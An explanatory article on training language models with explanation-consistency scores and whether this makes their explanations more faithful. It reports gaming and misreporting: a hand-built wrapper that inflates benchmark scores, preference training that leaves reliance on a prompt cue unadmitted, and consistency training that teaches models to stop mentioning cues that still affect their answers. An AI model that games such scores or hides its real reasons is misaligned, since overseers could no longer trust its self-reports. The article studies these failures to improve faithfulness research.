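# Does training on an explanation-consistency score make language models' explanations more faithful?

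## What explanation consistency and faithfulness are

Large language models can write out reasons for their own answers, but those reasons may explain little. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to explain why a hotel review was truthful and, separately, why it was deceptive. Both times it cited the review's heavy use of "positive language". Each explanation sounds sensible on its own, since happy guests and people paid to write fake reviews both praise hotels. But a reason that supports both verdicts equally well can't explain why the model reached one rather than the other.

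In this field, an explanation is any text in which a model gives reasons for its answer, whether it writes the text before the answer (a chain of thought) or after it (a post-hoc explanation). A consistency score is any computable measure of agreement between a model's explanations and its predictions. Several research groups now train models to raise such a score, hoping to make the explanations truer to whatever drove the predictions. They can easily measure whether the score rose, but it is much harder to tell whether the explanations became truer, partly because "truer" is hard to define.

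### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, and later work relies on this distinction. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's answer, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a reader. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It is trained to give the kind of reason a person would give, but nothing in that training ties the reason to the model's own decision. They worry most about a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a convincing but unfaithful explanation for the model's real grounds.

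In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to distinguish faithfulness from convincingness. An explanation that is both faithful and convincing keeps its wording, but the system behind it is replaced with one that reaches its decision in a different way. Readers would find the explanation just as convincing as before, but it would no longer be faithful. So nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful from its text alone.

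Faithfulness is also separate from whether the answer is right. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes, so they reject tests that grade explanations against labels supplied by people. A faithful explanation may report a bad reason. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) train models to admit when a cue (a hint in the prompt) swayed them, and they state that the training does not target the cue's influence on the answer. For example, a model can still defer to a purported Stanford professor, as long as its reasoning shows that it did.

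Some evidence suggests that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how faithful its explanations are. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, scored how far a model's answers and explanations drew on the same words of the question. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 18.6 on one set of commonsense questions when its answer was right and 18.2 when it was wrong. Across four question sets and two models, the gap was at most 1.1 points, and wrong answers sometimes scored higher. These scores measure consistency, so they are only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

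*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers were using "faithfulness" in two senses. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it reflects how the model decided. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so that editing the reasoning would change the answer. Only text that comes before the answer, such as a chain of thought, can meet that requirement, but an explanation written afterwards can still be accurate. The definition given above is the explanatory one, which is the sense that matters for the hotel review.

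### Why every measure is indirect

Checking an explanation directly would require knowing the model's true reason for its answer, which nobody does. For many models the weights are public, so in principle anyone could write out the entire computation behind an answer, but Zhao and Daumé remark that a person could not understand the result. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human graders who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them, and that graders without this understanding end up judging plausibility. Comparing the model's explanations with reference explanations written by people also measures plausibility, because the references record why a person thinks the correct answer is correct, while the model may have used an accidental pattern in its training data.

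Researchers can change the input and see how the model's answer and explanation change. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and asked whether it follows that the man is outdoors. The model put 99.8% on "neutral", meaning that the text leaves the question open. They then changed "building" to "greyish building" and ran the model afresh. This time it put 93.8% on "entailment", and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The explanation reads well but doesn't mention "greyish", so a reader would need the experiment to discover that this word had flipped the answer.

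An experiment like this shows one thing the answer depended on, but not the whole reason for it, and treating it as a test of faithfulness requires assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identified several that researchers had been making tacitly, including that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, and that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second assumption fits language models poorly. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, objects that the same model can give different answers and explanations when it runs on the same prompt again. It calls existing faithfulness tests unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the milder claim that faithfulness remains an open validation problem, because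 the available proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

Jacovi and Goldberg recommended assessing how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, rather than labeling them "faithful" or "unfaithful". They reasoned that an explanation is far shorter than the process it describes and must lose information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two don't match. Training studies need a graded measure anyway, because their claim is that faithfulness improved.

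### Do behavioural tests measure faithfulness at all?

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that the usual tests of faithfulness measure self-consistency instead. The tests give a model specially prepared inputs and compare its outputs. Self-consistency is agreement among those outputs, here between the model's answers and its explanations. Parcalabescu and Frank accept that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not that it is sufficient, because one set of internal computations could produce the answer while a different set produces an explanation that happens to fit. A model that has passed every test so far might also fail on an edit to the input that nobody has tried. They compare such testing to a long police interview and would prefer something closer to a lie detector, a test that examines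 the model's internals.

They backed the argument with an experiment, running the existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. The results varied widely. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of explanations that passed for one 7-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, got scores that had little to do with its explanations. It hardly reacts to changes in its input, so it scored 100% on a test that adds a misleading suggestion and counts an unchanged answer as a pass, and 0% on one that plants a mistake in the chain of thought and counts an unchanged answer as a failure.

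This disagreement is a little less damning than it looks, because a model need not do equally well on tests of different kinds of faithfulness. Planting a mistake in a chain of thought tests causal faithfulness, while inserting a word in the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it tests explanatory faithfulness. The individual percentages are also rough, since each task has only 100 examples. But the spread is far too wide for sampling noise to explain, so a high score on any single test deserves little trust.

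Siegel and colleagues (2024) replied to this argument that if inserting a word changes the model's output, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context. An explanation that omits the word therefore leaves out a real dependency, whatever the model's internals look like. They add that examining the internals doesn't guarantee a better test. Their example is a method meant to detect from a model's activations whether the model "knew" a statement was false, which often picked up features unrelated to knowledge instead.

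The reply seems right within limits, and it holds better for failures than for passes. As *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) puts it, such tests "rule out specific ways" in which an explanation can be unfaithful. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the word-insertion test. In the worst case, for 59% of instances, the test found an inserted word that changed the prediction but went unmentioned in the explanation. Even a failure leaves some doubt, because the inserted word may have shifted the model's attention to another part of the input that then determined the prediction. Some recent papers use a more modest label. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) calls its measure "behavioral faithfulness" and makes no claim about internal computation.

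### Four families of score

The scores that researchers have used for training and testing mostly belong to four families.

Log-odds support for the answer measures how strongly an explanation favours the model's answer over the opposite one. The model judges the review once with the explanation in the prompt and once without it, and the score is the change in the log-odds of its answer. A remark about positive language that fits both verdicts equally well should hardly change the log-odds.

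Attribution agreement compares attributions, which are numerical estimates of how much each input word contributed to an output. Admoni and colleagues compute one set for the answer and another for the explanation, then check whether the same words rank high in both. The second set estimates how much each input word influenced the explanation, whether or not the word appears in it.

The "greyish" experiment is based on the idea that the factors a model names in its explanation should match the factors that influenced its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this idea with a question about why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", the explanation should mention the secrecy. It should also leave out additions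 that didn't change the answer, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by repeating its entire input.

Simulatability is how well an observer who has the explanation can predict the model's answers. The observer is usually a second model, called the simulator, which predicts the first model's answers to counterfactual inputs. These are altered versions of the original input, such as the same patient record with a different age. Comparing the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation shows how much the explanation helped.

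Simulatability comes closest to measuring what people want explanations for, but its scores are easy to over-interpret. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models without any special training and found that explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the simulators' unaided accuracy and perfect prediction. When they replaced these explanations with ones from an outside model that had given the same answer, the figure fell only from 34.2% to 31.2% for the Qwen 3 family, and by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points for the other four families. The consistent drop suggests that models can convey some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but most of the help to the simulator came from information an outside model could supply.

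### From a score to a training signal

A program can compute any of these scores for thousands of explanations without anyone knowing the model's true reason, which makes the scores usable for training. The basic procedure is to sample several explanations from the model for the same question, score each one, and adjust the model to make explanations like the high-scoring ones more likely. The main methods differ in how they adjust the model.

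Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate chosen examples, which here are the explanations with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the low-scoring explanations. It trains the model on pairs of outputs, making the preferred output in each pair more probable relative to the other. Admoni and colleagues sample five explanations per question and pair the best with the worst, while Zhao and Daumé draw their pairs from the top and bottom of a ranking.

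Reinforcement learning scores explanations during training. The model writes a group of explanations, each receives its score as a reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones in the group more probable. The updated model then writes new ones. Cheah and colleagues use a reward of 1 when mention and influence agree and 0 when they do not. They argue that this approach suits the problem better than training on pairs prepared in advance. Which words influence a model depends on the model, so a label that was correct for one model may be wrong for another, or for the same model later in training.

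Rewarding agreement between a model's description of itself and its behavior can also change either one. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) describe a model that says it refuses requests for discriminatory content but then complies with one. Training can make the model consistent by correcting the description or by making it refuse, and they deliberately do both.

None of these procedures compares an explanation with the process that produced the answer. A rise in the score that training optimises (the target score) shows only that the optimisation worked. To learn about faithfulness, a researcher needs a held-out test, which is a measure of faithfulness that was not used in training or in choosing the model. Held-out tests are also indirect, for the reasons above, so an improvement on one still needs to be explained. The question for each study is therefore whether training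 on score A improves results on a held-out test B, and why.

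## How a consistency score can rise without more faithful explanations

If an explanation that supports both verdicts equally well can't be faithful, as in the hotel review, then consistency is necessary for faithfulness. Zhao and Daumé infer from this that a model trained to write more consistent explanations will write ones that are "therefore less unfaithful".

A higher consistency score doesn't establish that explanations are more faithful, because consistency can be necessary for faithfulness without being sufficient. Zhao and Daumé acknowledge that training might make explanations more consistent without making them more faithful, so they also ran a separate test.

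### What a necessary condition can show

If every faithful explanation is consistent, the share of a model's explanations that are faithful is a product:

P(faithful) = P(faithful given consistent) × P(consistent)

Training on a consistency score aims to raise P(consistent). Nothing in the necessity argument stops P(faithful given consistent) from falling at the same time.

Suppose a model writes 100 explanations, of which 38 are consistent and 20 are faithful. The 38 is about what Zhao and Daumé measured for Yi-1.5, the most consistent of their three models. The 20 is invented, because nobody knows the real number. Suppose also that all 20 faithful explanations are consistent, so P(faithful given consistent) is 20/38, or 0.53. Training then raises the number of consistent explanations to 95. If the probability stayed at 0.53, about 50 explanations would be faithful. If it dropped to 0.21,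 there would still be 20. If it dropped further, fewer explanations would be faithful than before training, even though the consistency rate rose from 38% to 95%.

The figure could easily drop to 0.21 if training leaves the 20 faithful explanations unchanged and turns 57 inconsistent ones into text that is consistent but still unfaithful. For example, an explanation for a "truthful" verdict might stop citing the review's positive language and instead cite a remark about the size of the room. The explanation now passes because the remark favours "truthful" over "deceptive", but the remark may not have influenced the verdict.

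The necessity argument does limit how many explanations could be faithful, to at most 38 before training and at most 95 afterwards. But only 20 were faithful before training, so the number was already below its limit. The consistency score alone can't show whether the number of faithful explanations rose when the limit did.

### Scores are noisy estimates of consistency

In the equation, consistency is a fact about an explanation, but a program can only estimate it, and a faithful explanation can get a low estimate. Zhao and Daumé estimate it with the log-odds score. Suppose a model puts 99% on "truthful" after reading a review alone, and 95% after reading the review with its own explanation. The model strongly favours "truthful" both times, but the log-odds fall from 4.6 to 2.9, so the score is −1.7, and Zhao and Daumé count any score below zero as inconsistent. The explanation might still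 be faithful. The model may have already taken the evidence into account, so that repeating it added nothing, while the unfamiliar prompt slightly lowered its confidence.

This may partly explain why so many explanations failed. The share scoring below zero was 62% for Yi-1.5, 75% for Llama-2 and 86% for Mistral. Fine-tuning had already made all three models accurate on the task, and so probably confident.

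The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Zhao and Daumé computed it with three different wordings and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The 90% interval was 0.21–0.33 for the pair of wordings that agreed least and 0.52–0.60 for the pair that agreed most. They call the score "relatively robust". These correlations mean that two wordings agree on which of two explanations is more consistent roughly 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

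With a noisy score, the equation needs a second term for explanations that are faithful despite a low score:

P(faithful) = P(faithful given high score) × P(high score) + P(faithful given low score) × P(low score)

If 5 of the 20 faithful explanations wrongly received low scores before training, part of the improvement could come from those 5 now scoring high, which would raise the score without any change in faithfulness.

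The necessity argument also doesn't automatically apply to other scores. For instance, a model might need some input words only to phrase its explanation, in which case a faithful explanation could score poorly on attribution agreement. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares three criteria and shows that any two of them can rank explanations differently. When two criteria disagree about which of two explanations is better, at least one of them ranks the less faithful explanation higher.

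### Three ways to raise the score

A model can raise its consistency score by better describing the causes of its answers, by changing its answers until they fit its explanations, or by writing text that exploits the scorer.

The researchers hope the score rises because the explanations describe the model's behavior more accurately. Suppose a model labels reviews "deceptive" when they lack concrete detail, but its explanations mention positive language instead. After training, its explanations would mention the lack of detail.

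When the answers change, the model keeps writing about positive language in its explanations but starts to label every gushing review "deceptive". The explanations haven't changed, but they now match the answers. Here, "drift" means any change in a model's answers that results from training it on explanations.

The ways an explanation can score higher without being more faithful depend on the scorer. A log-odds score rises if the explanation ends with "so this review is deceptive", because restating the answer makes it more probable even if the explanation gives no reason for it. This is called label leakage, and tests that use a student model try to correct for it. If a test checks whether the explanation mentions an influential word, the model can easily pass by listing every candidate word. If a program searches for phrases such as "the professor suggested" to decide whether an explanation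 reports that the model followed a cue, the model can include the phrase every time, whether or not the suggestion affected its answer.

Each of these can produce the same rise in the target score, and more than one can occur in a single training run. A proxy effect is a rise in the target score without a matching rise in faithfulness. Exploiting the scorer is clearly a proxy effect, but changed answers are harder to classify.

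### Does it count as a gain if the answers change?

On one view, a higher consistency score does mean more faithful explanations. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta and Frost, 2022) treats faithfulness as the "internal coherence" of predictions and explanations. It proposes two measures, restated in *DISCRET* (2024), a paper on estimating treatment effects. Consistency is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction. Sufficiency is the probability that another input to which the explanation applies gets the same prediction, even if the system would explain that input differently. Suppose a model labels a review "deceptive" and gives "positive language" as its explanation. It scores badly on sufficiency if it labels only some gushing reviews "deceptive", and well if it starts labelling all of them that way. Either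 measure can improve through a change in the predictions or a change in the explanations.

The reverse of Schuff and colleagues' thought experiment supports this view. If replacing the system can make a faithful explanation unfaithful, it can also do the opposite. Training that changes the answers replaces the system, so it can make an unfaithful explanation faithful.

The opposing view is that people usually want an explanation of the model they already have. A hotel that wants to know why a model flagged its reviews last month learns nothing from a new model whose decisions fit the old explanations. The new decisions may also be worse, because the real grounds for a decision are sometimes better than the stated ones. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) gives an example, using models trained to answer the same way with and without a cue.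 At every learning rate tried, the models became less likely to follow cues that pointed to the correct answer, and this drop was at least as large in absolute terms as the drop for misleading cues. If such a model says that it ignored a cue, the claim is now more likely to be true, but the model is also more likely to ignore helpful cues.

Both views seem right, but about different claims. If answers and explanations still match on new inputs, the explanations are more faithful to the trained model. But training has made the model's behaviour easier to describe without improving the model's ability to describe it. To show that a model has become better at reporting its reasons, researchers therefore have to separate changes in its answers from changes in its explanations. Some studies do this with scores that the model was not trained on.

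### Goodhart's law

The general worry is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a counterpart in training on explanations.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Training on a consistency score favors the explanations that score highest, and some of them score highly because of noise. Faithfulness will therefore improve less than the score does, even if the explanations do become more faithful.

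Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range in which a score correlated with what it was meant to measure. For example, mentioning an influential word may be evidence of faithfulness when explanations give two or three reasons each, but not when an explanation lists every word in the input.

In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated, but neither causes the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which more informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length makes answers longer without improving them. Similarly, a model that reports the real reasons for its answers may tend to mention specific details, but training a model to mention such details doesn't make them its real reasons.

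Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that actively manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak for this in 2022 but said later ones might be capable of it. A model can also learn to exploit the scorer without actively manipulating it. If explanations that restate the answer score higher, training makes them more common, even if nothing in the model represents the scorer.

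Cases where training changes the model's answers don't fit this scheme well. The four mechanisms assume a fixed goal, but here training changes what the explanations are supposed to describe.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the harm done by optimising a flawed measure depends on the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal. In the weak form of the law, optimising the measure further is useless, while in the strong form, which long-tailed discrepancies make more likely, it is harmful. This is a reason to be more careful with scores with no upper limit, such as log-odds, because a few phrases might get very large undeserved scores and then dominate the training data. A score that is either 0 or 1 limits how much any single explanation can gain by luck or trickery.

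Schuff and colleagues looked for the effect on a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and pick out supporting sentences as explanations. They had 75 crowdworkers rate the output of ten submitted systems and five artificial ones. They then calculated how well the leaderboard's main score correlated with the ratings of the submitted systems within a moving 12-month window. The correlations began moderately positive and declined over time, and some became negative. This evidence is suggestive at best, because with only ten systems each window contains few data points, and the ratings measure how good the explanations seem to people rather than how faithful they are.

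### A wrapper that games two benchmarks

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, gave a more direct demonstration. They worked with an older kind of explanation, a set of highlighted input words that supposedly mattered most to a classifier. The ERASER benchmark scores such highlights by deleting words and measuring the classifier's confidence in the label it originally predicted:

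- Comprehensiveness = confidence on the full input − confidence with the highlighted words removed.
- Sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full input.

Hsia and colleagues flipped the sign of ERASER's sufficiency score, so higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If a classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 40% confident after the highlighted words are removed, comprehensiveness is 0.3. The two scores can't add up to more than 1, because the confidence on the full input cancels out.

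The weakness is that a text with words deleted doesn't look like a normal text. Hsia and colleagues exploited this by putting a wrapper around an existing classifier:

1. They trained a second network to recognise whether an input is a full text, highlighted words alone, or a text with the highlighted words removed. For the last two, the network also identifies the label that the highlights were meant to explain.
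2. If the input is a full text, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier, so the prediction and the highlights stay the same.
3. If the input is highlighted words alone, the wrapper returns 100% confidence in the label.
4. If the highlighted words are missing, the wrapper returns 0% confidence in the label.

In the example, comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Hsia and colleagues tested the wrapper on film reviews (Movies) and yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), using several standard methods for choosing which words to highlight.

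| Dataset and highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sum of both scores, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.07 → 0.80 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
| Movies, random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 → 0.59 | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 → 0.73 | 0.04 → 0.98 |
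| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 → 0.73 | 0.16 → 1.00 |

The classifier's accuracy on full texts didn't change on either dataset. On the film reviews, even randomly chosen words, which have no connection to the classifier's decision, got a higher total with the wrapper (0.77) than the best real method did without it (0.37).

Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a benchmark built to catch highlights that encode a classifier's verdict without giving evidence for it, such as a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X trains a separate evaluator on randomly masked texts with their true labels, then tests how well it predicts the label from the highlighted words. A full stop would not help this evaluator predict the label. So they took the classifier's verdict and highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that verdict in the training data. With ten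 words, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time, against 92.5% for the classifier itself, a small enough drop to escape detection. With 100 words, it was right 92.4% of the time. The method used nothing from the classifier except its verdict, so the highlights could contain no information about how the classifier had reached it.

The EVAL-X exploit is closer to what could go wrong with language models, because the evaluator has the same role as a simulator. An explanation that gives typical reasons for the answer would help the simulator even if the model had used none of them.

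Constructed exploits like these show that a model can score almost perfectly without its explanations becoming more faithful, but not that ordinary training would find such an exploit. Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper by hand and specified which confidence it should return. A model in training would have to reach something equivalent through small steps that each raised the score. That seems unlikely for a detector of incomplete texts, but much easier for a habit such as restating the answer, which takes only a few extra words.

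Hsia and colleagues accept that people optimise benchmarks, since that is what benchmarks are for. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, required real advances in computer vision. They object that the explanation scores can be raised in much easier ways.

### Explanations that mention only the right kind of word

Some newer scores block the simplest exploits, such as repeating the whole input to pass the word-insertion test. Siegel and colleagues (2025) formally define a score as gameable up to a given value if some model can reach that value while its mentions of inserted words are statistically independent of whether those words affected its answers. They prove that the word-insertion test is gameable up to a perfect score. They also prove that the correlation between mentioning a word and being influenced by it isn't gameable above zero, because a positive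 correlation requires the model to mention influential words more often than others.

This guarantee is useful but limited, because a score can still rise for reasons that have little to do with faithfulness, such as the length of the explanations. Siegel and colleagues found higher correlations when they asked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for concise explanations than when they asked for comprehensive ones. They attribute this to how rarely inserted words change the model's answer. On one dataset, only 1.4% of insertions did, and when influential words are that rare, needless mentions lower the correlation much more than omissions do.

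An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a model's long explanations mention 80% of the influential words (those that changed its answer) and 40% of the others. With 1.4% of words influential, the correlation is about 0.10. If training shortens the explanations so that they mention only 40% of the influential words and 5% of the others, the correlation rises to about 0.18, although the explanations now omit 60% of the influential words instead of 20%. The shorter explanations might be better for some purposes, but they would be worse for finding hidden influences. Siegel and colleagues propose a different measure that combines results from explanations of several lengths, partly to avoid this problem.

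Siegel and colleagues also warn about training directly on such scores. Their test inserts only adjectives and adverbs, so a model might learn to write explanations that mention only adjectives and adverbs. It would still have to pick the influential ones to score well, so the explanations would contain some real information. But it could leave out every noun, verb and fact that affected the answer without losing any points. They worry even more about training on a faithfulness score together with human approval, because a model could learn to explain itself faithfully except where people would disapprove of its real reasons. They didn't train any of the 75 models in their study on the scores, so the study doesn't show whether either problem would occur.

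### Preference training that leaves a cue unmentioned

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) trained language models with reward models instead of a consistency score. Reward models are networks that rate how good a response seems, and developers commonly use them to train chatbots. A reward model takes only the prompt and the response as input, so it can't detect whether the reasoning in the response produced the answer.

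They set up two tasks in which the prompt contains a useful cue and an instruction not to use it. In Math Book, a model solves an algebra problem whose solution is in the prompt among other worked examples. In BiasQA, it fills in a pronoun in a sentence about, for example, a client and a toolmaker, and is told not to rely on stereotypes about professions. To check whether the model used the cue, they replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person", and compared the answers.

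The original model, a Llama with 8 billion parameters, already used the cue, usually without saying so. On Math Book, its accuracy was 18.1 percentage points higher when the solution was available, but it admitted using the solution only 1.6 points more often. The reward model encouraged this by rating correct answers above wrong ones and, among correct answers, giving lower ratings to those in which the model admitted using the solution.

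Ferreira and colleagues first used the reward model only to choose among sampled responses, without any training. On BiasQA, choosing the best of 16 raised the rate of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4%, while admissions rose from 23.3% to 30.3%. On Math Book, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6% and admissions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. But the higher accuracy on Math Book isn't in itself a sign of heavier reliance on the cue, because the advantage over the model without the solution shrank slightly, from 18.8 to 15.0 points.

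They then trained the model with DPO on the responses that the reward model rated highest and lowest out of ten. They also tested a remedy. Before the reward model rated a response, they checked whether removing the cue changed the model's answer. If the answer changed from the one the cue favoured to another, they added a confession to the response, such as a sentence admitting that it used the solutions. The reward model could then penalise hidden use of the cue as well as admitted use.

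The table gives the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful, meaning that the answer fitted the cue and changed without it, but the explanation didn't mention the cue. The results labelled "16 samples" use the majority answer among 16 responses.

| Training | Math Book, single response | Math Book, 16 samples | BiasQA, single response | BiasQA, 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
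| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B reward model with confessions | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B reward model with confessions | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Training with the ordinary reward models made explanations less faithful in six of the eight comparisons. The two exceptions were on BiasQA with the smaller reward model. Adding confessions helped in all eight, but on Math Book with 16 samples the results were still worse than with no training. A simpler version, which added the confession whenever the answer changed in any way, helped in six.

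The remedy doesn't specifically reward honesty. Ferreira and colleagues added the confession whether or not the model had already admitted to using the cue, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer using it. On BiasQA, reliance on the profession fell, while admissions typically became more common. The improvement therefore came partly from changed answers and partly from better descriptions. The experiment clearly shows that ordinary preference training can reduce faithfulness without anyone constructing an exploit. Whether training on a consistency score would do the same depends on the score, because many include some information about the model's behaviour that a reward model lacks.

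### Training a model to ignore a cue

"Consistency training" can also mean training a model to behave the same way with and without a cue. This concerns agreement between answers, not agreement between answers and explanations, but it can affect explanations too. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), developers take the model's response to a plain question and train the model to reproduce it when the prompt also contains a cue, such as an argument for a wrong option. That response doesn't mention the cue, so the same training example teaches the model both not to follow the cue and not to mention it. The model may learn one of these better than the other.

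Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, compared this with a method that leaves the text alone. Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT) samples 128 responses with the cue and 128 without it, and measures how often each set gives the answer that the cue favours. It then rewards each response to the prompt with the cue as follows:

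reward = −(rate with cue − rate without cue) × (1 if the response gives the cued answer, otherwise 0, − rate with cue)

If the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response with the cued answer scores −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and any other response scores −0.35 × (−0.4) = +0.14. Reinforcement learning then lowers the 40% towards 5%. The formula doesn't include the reasoning, so a response scores the same whether or not it mentions the cue.

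They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on one type of cue, and tested them on that type and five others with much harder questions. They measured how often the models mentioned the cue, using only questions where adding it had switched the answer to the cued one. BCT substantially reduced the mention rate in both models, for the trained cue and on average across the other five. As a control, they trained the models the same way on prompts without a cue. The mention rate stayed close to its original level, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the drop. RMCT didn't significantly reduce mentions for any of the five other cues.

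Models sometimes change their answers by chance, which could explain part of the fall in the mention rate, but not all of it. A model has no reason to mention the cue when the cue didn't cause the switch. If training removes most of the switches that the cue did cause, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain, and the mention rate falls without any concealment. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate the two kinds of switch. For GPT-OSS, however, mentions fell even though BCT didn't significantly reduce switching on the five other cues. For Llama, both methods reduced switching on those cues by about the same amount, but only BCT reduced mentions.

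In two fairly small models, ordinary training taught the models not to mention cues that still affected their answers. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward helped but didn't fully prevent this, since RMCT significantly reduced GPT-OSS's mentions of the cue it was trained on. Imran and colleagues point out that this can happen when nearly every response that follows a cue also mentions it, because penalizing responses that follow the cue then discourages mentioning it too.

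## Tests with a student model: the Prediction-EXplanation study

Zhao and Daumé trained three language models on a log-odds score they call PEX (Prediction-EXplanation consistency), then used a held-out test to check whether the explanations had become more faithful. They presented the study in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large language-processing conference. In the held-out test, a second model (the student) learns to imitate the first (the teacher) from a handful of its answers and explanations.

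The students imitated their teachers better when they learned from the trained explanations. It is harder to say what they learned, because the teachers were nearly always right, and a student can imitate an accurate teacher just by getting better at the task.

### From the weight of evidence to PEX

PEX adapts the weight of evidence, a statistical measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favours a hypothesis. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, illustrate it with a doctor who learns that a patient has a fever. If the fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight of evidence for flu is log 2, or about 0.69. There are two ways to calculate this number, and Bayes' rule makes them equal:

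- Log-odds version: log-odds of flu given the fever − log-odds of flu before knowing about the fever.
- Likelihood version: log of (probability of a fever if the patient has flu ÷ probability of a fever if the patient doesn't).

In Zhao and Daumé's adaptation, the hypothesis is the model's answer and the evidence is its explanation. The likelihood version then compares how probable the model is to write an explanation when justifying "truthful" with how probable it is to write the same text when justifying "deceptive". This fits the hotel example well, since a remark about positive language that the model would write equally readily for both verdicts scores zero. But estimates of the probability of a whole text are often unreliable and depend on its length, so Zhao and Daumé used the log-odds version in their experiments:

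PEX = log-odds of the answer given the review and the explanation − log-odds of the answer given the review alone

The two versions agree only if the model's probabilities obey Bayes' rule across different prompts. Nothing guarantees this, and the published averages suggest that they don't. If a model samples explanations for its own answer, the likelihood version's average over those samples is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is never negative. At most 13.5% of the samples could score below −2, because a model rarely justifies an answer such as "truthful" with a text that it would be over seven times as likely to write for "deceptive". Yet before any training on PEX, the log-odds score that Zhao and Daumé computed had a negative average for five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the lowest was −6.5. Their score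 therefore behaves quite differently from the likelihood version, which is the one that fits their definition of consistency.

### What a negative score means

PEX measures a change in confidence, so it depends heavily on how confident the model was to begin with. The top row of this table is the earlier example of a fall from 99% to 95%:

| Confidence in the answer from the review alone | Confidence after adding the explanation | PEX |
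|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 2.94 − 4.60 = −1.65 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 − 0 = 0.41 |
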